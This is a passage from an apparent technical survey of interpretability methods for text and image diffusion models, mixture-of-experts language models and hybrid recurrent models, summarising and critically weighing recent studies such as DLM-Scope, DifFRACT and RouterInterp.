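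*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) measured when features for a text's topic, sentiment and style became active in four text diffusion models. In MDLM, which has 124 million parameters, topic features reached half of their total growth after 2% of the steps and sentiment features after 23%. In the much larger Dream-7B, all the growth came in the last quarter of the steps. A researcher who recorded activations at only one step could therefore miss a feature or misjudge its importance.

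Within a single denoising step, however, each block still adds its output to a residual stream, so the arithmetic behind direct attribution and virtual weights holds. The difficult part is connecting one step to the next.

### Sparse autoencoders on text diffusion models

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two left-to-right models for comparison, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Dream and Qwen are a close match because Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights. LLaDA and LLaMA have similar architectures, but *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) notes that LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch. The SAEs had about 16,000 features each and covered six layers of each model.

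Wang and colleagues had to decide which positions to train their SAEs on, a choice that doesn't arise for ordinary language models. An unmasked position holds a known word, while a masked one holds only the network's developing guess. The group trained separate SAEs on the two kinds and varied the share of masked tokens so that the training data covered every stage of generation. The choice arises only in models that use masks, and *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that some text diffusion models don't.

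A language model then described the features, and the group scored each description by how well it predicted which passages would activate the feature. A feature for the letters "ht" scored 100%, one for the Internet of Things 93%, and one for the letter "e" only 29%.

The researchers measured what the SAEs failed to capture by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and recording the change in the model's loss. In ordinary models the loss usually rises, but in the early layers of the diffusion models it sometimes fell when the SAE used few features. Wang and colleagues treat this as a strength of the SAEs, but a perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss also means that the SAE altered the computation. The SAE may have filtered out noise that the blanks introduce, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

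### Steering at every step

The group also used the features for *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream to push the output towards a concept:

x′ = x + α · m · v

Here v is the feature's direction, m is a scale for its activation and α is the strength. In the diffusion models, they repeated this at each of 30 denoising steps while the model wrote 30 tokens. They steered every position in Dream, but only the masked ones in LLaDA. The overall score was

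S = C + 0.3 · P

C measures how much more strongly the text expressed the concept. P is the relative fall in perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. A negative P therefore means the text became less fluent.

| Layer | Qwen: C / P / S | Dream, SAE trained on masked positions: C / P / S | Dream, SAE trained on unmasked positions: C / P / S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.22 / −0.26 / 0.14 | 0.22 / −0.37 / 0.11 | 0.20 / −0.64 / 0.01 |
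| 23 | 0.28 / −0.43 / 0.15 | 0.35 / −0.35 / 0.24 | 0.26 / −0.33 / 0.16 |
| 27 | 0.03 / −0.19 / −0.02 | 0.29 / 0.01 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.18 / 0.38 |

Dream's best score was 0.38 and Qwen's was 0.15. Most of this advantage comes from layer 27, the deepest tested, where steering Qwen barely worked. At layer 14, Qwen scored higher than Dream with either SAE. Wang and colleagues put the typical advantage in deep layers at 2 to 10 times, but such a ratio has no clear meaning when the baseline is negative. Steering also reduced fluency almost everywhere. At layer 23, for example, it raised Dream's perplexity by about a third.

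Comparing steering at 30 steps in Dream with steering in a single left-to-right pass in Qwen is fairer than it may seem. The two take similar computing time, since Qwen also runs 30 times to write 30 tokens, and evaluating one SAE took 13 minutes on either model. What steering adds to Dream's residual stream also doesn't build up across steps, because each step starts again from the tokens. Earlier steering affects later steps only through the words already fixed.

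The denoising models still receive more steering. Steering 30 positions at each of 30 steps makes 900 additions, whereas steering a left-to-right model once at each new position makes 30. The group used the same output length and range of strengths for all the models, but the same α can have a different effect in each. In one set of examples from Dream, the output also depended on the number of steps, with ten producing text that kept repeating the concept and 50 producing smoother text that mentioned it only briefly. A fairer test would tune the strength separately for each model and compare how strongly the concept appears at equal fluency.

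Constant steering may also work poorly on diffusion models. Zhou and colleagues instead used an adaptive schedule, which concentrated the intervention on the steps at which the relevant features were growing. On MDLM, both methods raised a classifier's average confidence that the text had the desired property from 34% to about 89%, but perplexity rose from 46 to 60 with the adaptive schedule and to 86 with constant steering. Across the four models, the adaptive schedule gave better quality in 82% of comparisons at equal confidence. At equal quality, it gave higher confidence in only 47% of comparisons.

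The best time to steer also seems to depend on the model. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering had the most effect in the early steps, but Dream's features emerge late.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of fluency. Zhou and colleagues found that strong steering made LLaDA repeat itself, which artificially lowered its perplexity. On Dream, perplexity agreed well with a language model's judgements of fluency, so the Dream scores in the table are more trustworthy than the LLaDA scores. The results show that SAE features can steer diffusion models, but not that these models are inherently easier to steer.

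### The order in which words appear

Accuracy can depend heavily on which predictions the sampler keeps. Wang and colleagues ran Dream on 800 school mathematics problems, fixing one token per step. Dream solved 8% of them when the sampler chose positions at random, and 56% or 59% when it kept the most confident predictions first, depending on how the sampler measured confidence.

To see what differed inside the model, Wang and colleagues compared the strongest SAE features at each position with those one step earlier. In the random order, the features changed little. In the confidence-based orders, they changed more at first, while the positions were still blank, and then settled. In deep layers, they kept changing even after the sampler had fixed the word. The researchers suggest that these patterns could help people design better orders. But they compared only three orders and didn't intervene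 on the features, so the changes may accompany better answers without helping to cause them.

*Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports that, of the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, LLaDA writes mostly from left to right, with reversals of only a word or two, while Dream is more flexible. Researchers therefore need to record the generation order for the model and sampler they are studying.

### Reusing the SAEs after instruction tuning

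Wang's group also tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Dream worked on the version tuned to follow instructions. From layer 1 to layer 23, the base model's SAEs changed the loss by almost the same amount as SAEs trained on the tuned model itself. At layer 27, the base model's SAE increased the loss much more than the tuned model's SAE when the tuned model was responding to instructions. Steering also worked best at layer 27, so researchers could reuse most of the SAEs but would probably have to retrain the one most useful for steering.

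### Tracing circuits in an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted transcoders and attribution graphs to FLUX.1[schnell]. At the resolution they used, the model represents a picture as 1,024 patches and the prompt as 512 text positions. The first 19 blocks process the patches and text in separate streams that exchange information only through attention, and the next 38 process them together. The group trained a transcoder for each stream in the first 16 blocks, 32 in all, with 49,152 features each.

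Because activations change as the noise disappears, each transcoder also receives the timestep t, which indicates the current noise level. It uses t to adjust its input x before the usual calculation:

x′ = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

Suppose a feature becomes active when its input exceeds 2, and the input is 1.5 at two different steps. If the shift is zero and the scale is 0 at the first step and 1 at the second, the adjusted inputs are 1.5 and 3, so the feature is active only at the second step. The direction it writes stays the same. The conditions that activate a feature can therefore vary between steps without a separate dictionary for each step.

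The group retrained the transcoders for two layers without this adjustment for the timestep. Removing it made almost no difference in the image stream. In the text stream, the error roughly doubled in one layer, and the other layer needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error.

To trace a circuit, Mazur and colleagues choose a prompt, a step and one target feature at one position. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales, as in a language model. The contribution of an earlier feature to the target is then

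A = z · [(g ⊙ gate) · d]

where z is the earlier feature's activation and d is the direction it writes. The gradient g measures how the target's input responds to changes in the stream. The gate is a set of multipliers that FLUX applies to a block's output, which vary with the timestep, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Apart from the gate, this is the same product of activation and virtual weight as in a text model. Since attention joins the two streams, an edge can lead from a word in the prompt to a patch of the picture.

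One graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU. The graph for an image feature starts with about 10,000 nodes, because the same feature at two patches counts as two nodes. The group adds up each feature's contributions over all positions and prunes the weak features, which leaves about 310 nodes. A feature's positive and negative contributions at different positions can cancel in this sum, so the group keeps a map of where each feature was active.

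### From the prompt to the picture

Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps. The text stream's share of attribution fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last. In an intervention that supported this pattern, suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of 36 pictures, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

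The prompt may have contributed more to the picture than its final share of 5%. Each graph starts from the partly denoised picture at the beginning of its step, so anything the prompt contributed in earlier steps counts as coming from the image.

The group found the same trend in two other generators. It was almost as strong in FLUX.1[dev] but weaker in SD3.5-medium, where the image stream's share reached only 64% by the last step tested.

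The graphs also helped explain and reduce a common error. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX usually draws a red one. In the graph, features for "stop sign" push the red feature up more strongly than features for "white" push it down. Across eight prompts of this kind, FLUX produced the requested colour in 36% of pictures. Suppressing the red feature raised this to 56%, and also suppressing three source features from the graph raised it to 82%.

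A simpler method, which chose three extra features that tended to be active together with the red one, reached 77%, a difference from 82% that was not statistically significant. A human rater judged that this method destroyed the object in 22% of pictures, compared with 14% for the graph, but the gap was 2.5 percentage points when a vision-language model rated the same pictures. The graph had a clearer advantage in FLUX.1[dev], though only the vision-language model rated those results.

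These interventions multiplied the features' activations by −80. They are good evidence that the features can control colour, but weaker evidence of how much the features matter at normal strengths.

### How much the graphs explain

The group tested the graphs more directly by removing single features from the original FLUX and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs with an image feature as their target and 0.55 for those with a text feature. Ameisen and colleagues reported 0.72 in a similar test on a language model. But the 86 graphs came from the group's own case studies, so they are not an independent sample.

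Features accounted for 84% of the input to text targets but only 46% of the input to image targets. Another 30% of the input to image targets came from transcoder errors and from features that the group had not traced further. Each graph explains a single feature rather than a whole picture, and the analysis leaves out the last 41 of the model's 57 blocks.

Like the graphs for language models, each graph holds for only one prompt, because the frozen attention weights and the set of active features would differ for another prompt. In a diffusion model, each graph also holds for only one denoising step.

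The features a graph identifies can still be useful elsewhere. The researchers picked five features from a graph for a baseball bat, all for related words such as "glove" and "batter", and suppressed them on 16 prompts. Human raters judged that 87.5% of the resulting pictures kept the object's shape but no longer showed a recognisable bat. The figure was only 37.5% when the vision-language model rated the pictures, so it is uncertain how well the effect carried over.

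### What carries over from language models

Adapting a tool to diffusion models is different from reusing existing findings about a language model. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) tested whether such findings can be reused by comparing Qwen with Dream, the diffusion model built from it. They ranked the connections between components by their influence on the answer and kept the top 1,000 in each model.

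On a task about who received something in a short story, the two models shared about 320 of these connections. Removing the shared ones cut accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of others left it at 92%. On a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the models shared only about 16, and the average depth of the important components moved from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8. An existing circuit may therefore remain useful after conversion to diffusion on one task and be almost useless on another. Kong and colleagues analysed only problems that both models solved, about a fifth of the total for the number puzzle.

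Diffusion can also make some interpretability methods easier to apply. Attribution methods often need a baseline that represents missing information, and an ordinary language model has no natural one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a diffusion model's mask token can serve as this baseline, because the model learns during training to treat it as missing information.

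Most interpretability tools built for language models still work within a single denoising step. SAEs, transcoders and ablation needed only moderate changes, mainly training data from every noise level and, for some transcoders, the timestep as an extra input. Steering needed a schedule across denoising steps, and the graphs for images needed a new endpoint because image models do not predict a next word.

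The largest gap is in tracing decisions across steps. Neither Wang's group nor Mazur's followed a decision from the step where the model made it to the finished output. Such tracing may be easier in masked-text models, where the basic procedure passes only the chosen tokens and the remaining blanks from one step to the next. An image model passes on the whole partly denoised picture, and a graph would have to show how each earlier step changed it.

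## Mixture-of-experts models

Making a dense transformer larger increases the computation needed for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model avoids much of this increase because each layer has many feed-forward networks in parallel, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them per token. The design is now common among leading language models. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, noted that the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures on one leaderboard were all MoE models.

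### How a router chooses experts

The router is a matrix with one row per expert. It multiplies the vector x that enters the block and gives each expert a score:

s = W_r · x

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the block adds the weighted sum of the experts' outputs to the residual stream:

y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2, so the layer runs the two highest-scoring experts. If it applies softmax to those two scores alone, as gpt-oss does, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Some models apply softmax to all the scores before choosing experts, which would give 0.64 and 0.24.

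The output is still a sum, so direct attribution works as before, with one term per expert. However, the sum can now change abruptly. If the third expert's score rose from 0 to 1.01, it would replace the second expert, whose contribution would vanish. A gradient-based method estimates the effect of a very small change, so it would miss the switch. A researcher could hold the router's choice fixed, as attribution graphs do with attention weights, but the resulting graph would not explain why the router chose those experts.

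### Load balancing

Without intervention, a router tends to favour a few experts early in training. These receive more updates and soon dominate the layer, while the rest stay undertrained. Uneven use also slows the model down, because developers often place experts on different chips and the busiest one holds up the others. Developers therefore usually add a penalty to the training loss:

L = N · Σ fᵢ · pᵢ

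N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one choice per token, even use gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. Sending every token to one expert with probability 1 gives 4.

The penalty can prevent experts from specialising, depending on which tokens it is calculated over. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that most open training frameworks calculated it separately for each micro-batch, a handful of passages that often come from the same field. If all the passages are computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code evenly across all the experts.

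The group compared this with a penalty calculated over a much larger and more varied batch. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, using 512 passages instead of 4 lowered perplexity from 8.17 to 8.04. Experts also became more specialised. With small batches, no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics, but with large ones, many received over 20% of the mathematics tokens. In a control experiment, the researchers calculated the penalty on a random sample of the large batch, with only as many tokens as a small batch holds. Perplexity was again 8.04, so the improvement came from the variety of the text and not from the number of tokens.

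Newer models differ in how they balance their experts. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 applies the penalty over the large batch, while DeepSeek-V3 mainly adjusts the router's scores directly instead of changing the training loss. Both approaches leave experts freer to specialise, so a finding about experts in one model may not hold in another.

### Counting the routes

gpt-oss-20b chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. The number of possible sets in one layer is

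(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960

Over 24 layers, that allows 35,960²⁴ routes for a single token, or about 2 × 10¹⁰⁹. Nobody could describe them one by one.

The model may still be readable despite its number of possible routes. There are also far too many possible 20-word sentences to list, but people understand new ones because they know the words and the grammar. The routes in gpt-oss-20b are all combinations of 768 experts, chosen by 24 routers. Dense models also have huge numbers of possible activation patterns. Just 32 neurons that can each be on or off have over four billion patterns, and a real layer has thousands of neurons. The number of routes would matter more if researchers could not work out what a route does from the experts on it.

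Tokens also use the routes very unevenly. Ye and colleagues recorded the highest-scoring expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens in English, Chinese and Spanish. There are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths through these layers. If tokens took paths at random, we would expect only one or two pairs of tokens to share a path. Instead, the researchers describe thousands of groups of tokens with identical paths and related meanings. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat.

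The router's simplicity helps explain this. It computes 32 scores, so it can read at most 32 directions of a stream with 2,880 dimensions. Ye and colleagues split the stream into the part the router can read and the part it can't, then grouped tokens by each part separately. Ten tokens from a group based on the readable part included 4.3 different ones on average, compared with 1.1 in groups based on the other part, which mostly repeated a single token. The router therefore seems to respond more to what a word does in its context than to the word itself. However, this test grouped tokens with a clustering algorithm rather than by the model's actual paths, so the evidence about those paths consists mainly of examples.

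### One subject per expert

The name "mixture of experts" suggests a simpler way to interpret these models. If one expert handled medicine, another mathematics and a third storytelling, researchers could learn a lot about what the model was doing from a list of the active experts.

Researchers have mostly failed to find such experts. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, recount that the developers of Mixtral, an earlier MoE model, saw no obvious link between experts and topics. Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis on gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 kinds of source, including code, legal text and scientific papers. For each expert and source, they calculated

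preference = share of the expert's tokens from the source / share of all tokens from the source

Most of these values were close to 1, although a few experts strongly favoured one source. If each source had its own experts, most values would be near 0 and a few would be very high.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports similar results using a different method, which decodes each expert's contribution to the stream into words. For about 15% of 8,192 experts, the top ten words clearly belonged to a single category. Another 12% mainly handled very common tokens and word fragments.

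### Two hypotheses about specialisation

A layer has far fewer experts than there are narrow topics in text, so each expert has to handle several. Lasy and colleagues compare two hypotheses about which topics share an expert. The *domain specialisation hypothesis* is that an expert's topics are related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. The *superposed specialisation hypothesis* is that they are mostly unrelated, such as diseases and electronic components.

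The group gives two reasons to expect one expert to handle unrelated topics. One is that related topics, such as anatomy and diseases, often come up together, so an expert responsible for both would often have to process them at once, and the two computations could interfere. Diseases and diodes rarely appear together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Superposition also relies on features rarely being active at the same time.

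The other reason is the load-balancing penalty. If the penalty covers only a few passages on the same subject, the router has to divide that subject among many experts, and each expert ends up with pieces of many subjects. It is unclear how much this matters for the models in the study. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, trained on batches of 4 million tokens, and OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss. The effect also depends on how many passages the penalty covered, which can be far fewer than the whole batch.

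### Testing the hypotheses with RouterInterp

Lasy and colleagues used SAE features from the residual stream to find out what sends tokens to an expert. They estimated how much each feature adds to the expert's *margin*, which is its score minus the score it has to beat to be chosen. For example, if an expert scores 1.2 and has to beat 1.0, its margin is 0.2. Removing a feature that contributes 0.3 would lower the margin to −0.1, and the router would no longer choose the expert. The researchers ranked features by how much more each contributed when the router chose the expert than when it didn't, and assigned each feature to at most one expert.

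For each expert, they took the 20 highest-ranked features, had a language model describe them and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert covered one subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. If they were scattered at random over 50 equal clusters, they would occupy about

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. A typical expert's features are therefore more closely related than a random set, but much too varied to belong to a single topic.

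This is good evidence against narrow, single-topic experts, though a prediction of exactly one cluster is very strict. A programming expert could have features for brackets, function names and error messages, which might fall into three clusters. The clusters are also probably unequal in size, which would lower the random figure, so experts may be even closer to random than they appear.

Explanations of individual experts show that a single expert can respond to unrelated kinds of text. One expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries, such as "bruised", to code and scientific notation, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes. Another expert handles both instructions in C code and the names of herbs and spices.

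### Predicting and explaining the router's choices

The router's choice of an expert can be predictable even when that expert handles many topics. Lasy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each expert to predict whether the router would choose it. They measured the classifiers' performance with the F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with *recall*, the share of actual cases that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.

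| Information given to the classifier | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 | OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| The current token | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| The current and previous tokens | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| The most active dimensions of the stream | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| SAE features | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The router is a linear function, so a linear classifier is expected to predict it well. The score of 0.73 shows that features with readable descriptions retain much of the information that determines the router's choice. The score varied by layer, from 0.44 in layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b to 0.79 in layer 20. The SAE also reconstructed the stream least accurately in layer 16.

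RouterInterp is the group's method for going from good predictions to explanations that a person can use. It gives a language model passages that activate each of an expert's top 45 features, including some passages that went to the expert and some that did not. The model then describes what distinguishes the two sets. A second language model uses this description to judge which of 100 new passages used the expert, as 15 of them did.

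RouterInterp's explanations had an average F1 score of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.26, so the token lists were barely useful on gpt-oss-20b. RouterInterp is clearly better, but its explanations are still rough. An explanation with the average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64 would select about 20 of the 100 passages, and only about 10 of those would be right. Increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 made the descriptions about 90 tokens longer but raised the score by only 0.03.

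A rival method, from *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), did worse in the RouterInterp test, scoring 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. It labels an expert from the passages in which that expert's output is largest. The paper reported F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts and concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.

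Much of the gap comes from the tests. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67, and they drew the positives from the expert's strongest examples. Their labels may correctly describe an expert's most prominent role but miss its others.

### Evidence for more coherent experts

A month after RouterInterp, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, reported much more orderly experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 per token. They trained SAEs on the output of the MoE block instead of on the residual stream before it. Because that output is a weighted sum, the input to each SAE feature splits exactly into one part per expert, plus a constant:

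input to feature = Σ gᵢ · (w · Eᵢ(x)) + b

Here w is the direction that the feature reads. If one expert contributes 3 and another contributes 1, the first supplies 75% of the feature's positive input. The group counted an expert as a main source of a feature if it supplied at least 20% of that input on average.

In the three layers tested, 85–93% of features had only one or two main sources. The router's weights can't account for this, because in layer 30 the top expert supplied 51% of a feature's input on average, while the largest router weight averaged only 23%. Most pairs of experts had almost no features in common. When GPT-5.5 interpreted samples of each expert's features, the experts fell into 11 broad domains with finer divisions inside them. One expert specialised in Java and Android, and another in the visible parts of websites.

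These results conflict with RouterInterp less than they first appear to. A feature can depend on a single expert even if that expert handles many topics. Each SAE in the Qwen3 study has about a million features, so an expert is a main source for more than 8,000 of them on average. Many of these could concern minor topics that a summary of the most common themes would leave out. One of the experts that Zhuo and colleagues highlight covers both geography and weather.

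The findings still differ somewhat, as the Qwen3 experts do seem to have clearer themes. Qwen3's developers balanced its experts over large, varied batches, which may have let the experts specialise more. The methods also differ. RouterInterp examines what leads the router to choose an expert, while the Qwen3 study examines the expert's output. Applying both methods to the same model would show how much each difference matters.

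### Less superposition inside each expert

Other research suggests that MoE models may be easier to interpret than dense ones at a smaller scale. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) adapted the toy experiments on superposition to MoE networks. They gave every network 100 features and 20 dimensions. The dense network used all 20 dimensions together, while the MoE networks divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

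The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose. Features in different experts can't interfere with one another, because each expert has its own dimensions. The MoE networks had less superposition partly because they stored fewer features in total, and they reconstructed their inputs less accurately than the dense network at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

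The experts also didn't all become clean specialists in these experiments. In another test, the group trained 100 networks with ten experts each. With a standard starting point, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly, 387 represented one and 152 represented two or more. The group cautions that the results may not carry over to large models, because the data were artificial and the networks had no attention.

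Evidence from real models offers some support. Herbst and colleagues tested 12 language models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, and found that single neurons in MoE experts detected the concepts better than single neurons in dense models. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token. However, the comparison may favour MoE models. For each concept, they used the best expert in the best layer, which gave MoE models many more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it.

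Lasy and colleagues point out that these findings are compatible with RouterInterp, because the findings concern the features inside an expert, while RouterInterp concerns what the router sends there. Suppose an expert has two dimensions and stores a feature for injuries as (1,0) and a feature for diodes as (0,1). The features don't overlap, so anyone who looks inside the expert can tell them apart. But the router sends both kinds of token to this expert, so someone who knows only that the expert is active can't tell which topic is present.

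The two findings may have a common cause. Chaudhari and colleagues note that a feature competes for space only with other features in the same expert. The model can therefore reduce interference by placing features that are rarely active at the same time in the same expert, and these features will often be unrelated.

This limits what researchers can learn in practice from studying a model's experts. Lasy and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching off a small set of experts reliably changed whether a model refused harmful requests. This shows that those experts help to produce refusals, but they may also do many other things. A monitor that tracked only those experts could therefore raise false alarms, and removing them could damage unrelated abilities.

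### MoE-X

Some researchers have instead changed the architecture to make experts easier to read. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, start from the fact that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward block in which most neurons are switched off. In small models trained on chess, they had found that wide blocks with few active neurons were easier to interpret. But the neurons within a chosen expert are usually nearly all active, so their design, MoE-X, makes two changes:

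- Each expert uses ReLU, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.
- The router favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. It estimates this number from the average and spread of each expert's weights, which is much cheaper than running every expert.

Chess allows an objective test because the true position of every piece is known. The group trained small models on records of games and checked how well their neurons matched facts about the board. *Coverage* measures how well the best single neuron detects each fact, and *reconstruction* measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

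| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model (GPT-2 design) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary MoE (Switch Transformer) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.210 and 0.212 | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |

Nearly all the gain in coverage came from switching to an MoE model. MoE-X's own changes mainly improved reconstruction, and most of that improvement came from ReLU. ReLU experts with an ordinary router reached a reconstruction score of 0.829, and the new router raised this to 0.840. All the models used the same number of parameters per token, but the MoE models had more in total.

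On one standard test of ordinary text, the small version of MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for the ordinary MoE model and 22.8 for the dense one. The medium version did slightly better than the ordinary MoE model on two of four tests and slightly worse on the other two. So MoE-X seems to lose little performance.

An SAE applied to the small dense model worsened performance far more, raising perplexity from 22.8 to 31.6. Descriptions of neurons in the small MoE-X model were about as accurate as descriptions of that SAE's features, and descriptions of neurons in the medium MoE-X model were more accurate. The medium model used only 555 million parameters per token, so it is uncertain whether the results would hold in much larger models.

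### Monet and very large numbers of experts

If experts mix topics because there are too few of them, adding more could help. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found evidence for this in image models, where individual experts became steadily more specific to one class of object as their number rose from 32 to 1,024. Monet, a language model design by Park and colleagues, uses far more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues describe it as raising the number towards the size of a vocabulary, so that developers can edit what a model can do by switching experts on or off.

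Scoring so many experts one by one would take a lot of computation, so Monet identifies each expert by a pair of codes, one from each of two lists. With 500 codes in each list, for example, a router can choose among 250,000 experts using only 1,000 scores. The disadvantage is that experts with the same code also share part of their score.

In the chess test, both versions of Monet predicted moves slightly better than the dense model but scored lower on both measures of interpretability. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues suspect that the shared codes are responsible, because these codes prevent the router from choosing each expert independently. The test may be somewhat unfair to Monet, since it scored individual neurons, whereas Monet is meant to make whole experts readable. It also came from the developers of a competing design.

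Lasy and colleagues report that Park's group found routing easier to interpret with many more experts. They object more generally that this approach requires more experts than is efficient for a given training budget, and more than most leading open models have.

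## Models that mix attention with recurrent layers

Mixture-of-experts models change a transformer's feed-forward blocks, while hybrid models replace most of its attention with *recurrent layers*, which compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. This is meant to reduce the computation and memory needed to process long texts. Soule and Bergmann explain in *IBM Granite 4.0* that doubling the length of a text quadruples the calculations in a standard transformer but only doubles them in a recurrent layer, whose memory use stays the same.

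### What a recurrent layer stores

Softmax attention keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token, in a store called the *KV cache*. A recurrent layer has a single state, which it updates with each new token. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, give the formula for Mamba-2, a widely used kind of recurrent layer. If each value is a single number, it simplifies to

new state = a · (old state) + v · k

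output = q · state

Here k and v are the token's key and value, q is the current query, and a is a decay factor that lets older information fade.

Suppose the keys have two dimensions and nothing decays. The layer stores the value 5 under the key (1,0) and the value 3 under the key (0,1). The state is then (5,3), and the query (1,0) correctly returns 5. The layer then stores the value 2 under a third key, (0.6,0.8), and the state becomes (6.2,4.6). The query (1,0) now returns 6.2 instead of 5, and the query (0.6,0.8) returns 7.4 instead of 2. In two dimensions, a third key must overlap at least one of the other two, so the stored values interfere, much as features do in superposition.

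Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, corrects the state instead of only adding to it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how a closely related layer does this. The layer retrieves the value the state already holds under the new key, subtracts it from the new value and writes the difference. In the example, the state (5,3) returns 5.4 for the third key, whose new value is 2, so the layer writes −3.4 and the state becomes (2.96,0.28). The third key now correctly returns 2, but the first returns 2.96 instead of 5.

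Real models have much larger states, but they also process much longer texts. According to Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-9B, each head in a recurrent layer has 128 dimensions, so it can hold at most 128 keys without overlap. The model accepts texts of up to 262,144 tokens.

### What is harder to see

A recurrent layer adds its output to the residual stream like any other, so direct attribution and the logit lens still apply. But a researcher can no longer look up which earlier tokens the layer drew on, because it never computes attention weights. Mamba-2 allows a partial substitute. Its formula expands into a sum over all earlier tokens, in which the value of token s has the weight

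weight(s) = (product of the decay factors since s) · (q · k(s))

These weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. They also leave out the layer's short convolution, which separately mixes neighbouring tokens.

Activation patching is also less precise in recurrent layers. In an attention layer, a researcher can replace the stored key and value of one token without changing the rest. A recurrent state has no separate entry for each token, so researchers have to replace the whole state or change the token's vector before the layer writes it to the state.

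### Current hybrids

Most hybrids keep some attention layers, so some attention patterns remain. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that 4 of the 52 layers in NVIDIA's 8B model use attention, but the 52 include feed-forward layers, while the table counts only layers that move information between tokens. The figures for the two Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

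| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 8 | 3:1 |
| Granite 4.0-H (40-layer versions) | 36 | 4 | 9:1 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 24 | 4 | 6:1 |
| Kimi Linear | 20 | 7 | 3:1 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 | 3:1 |

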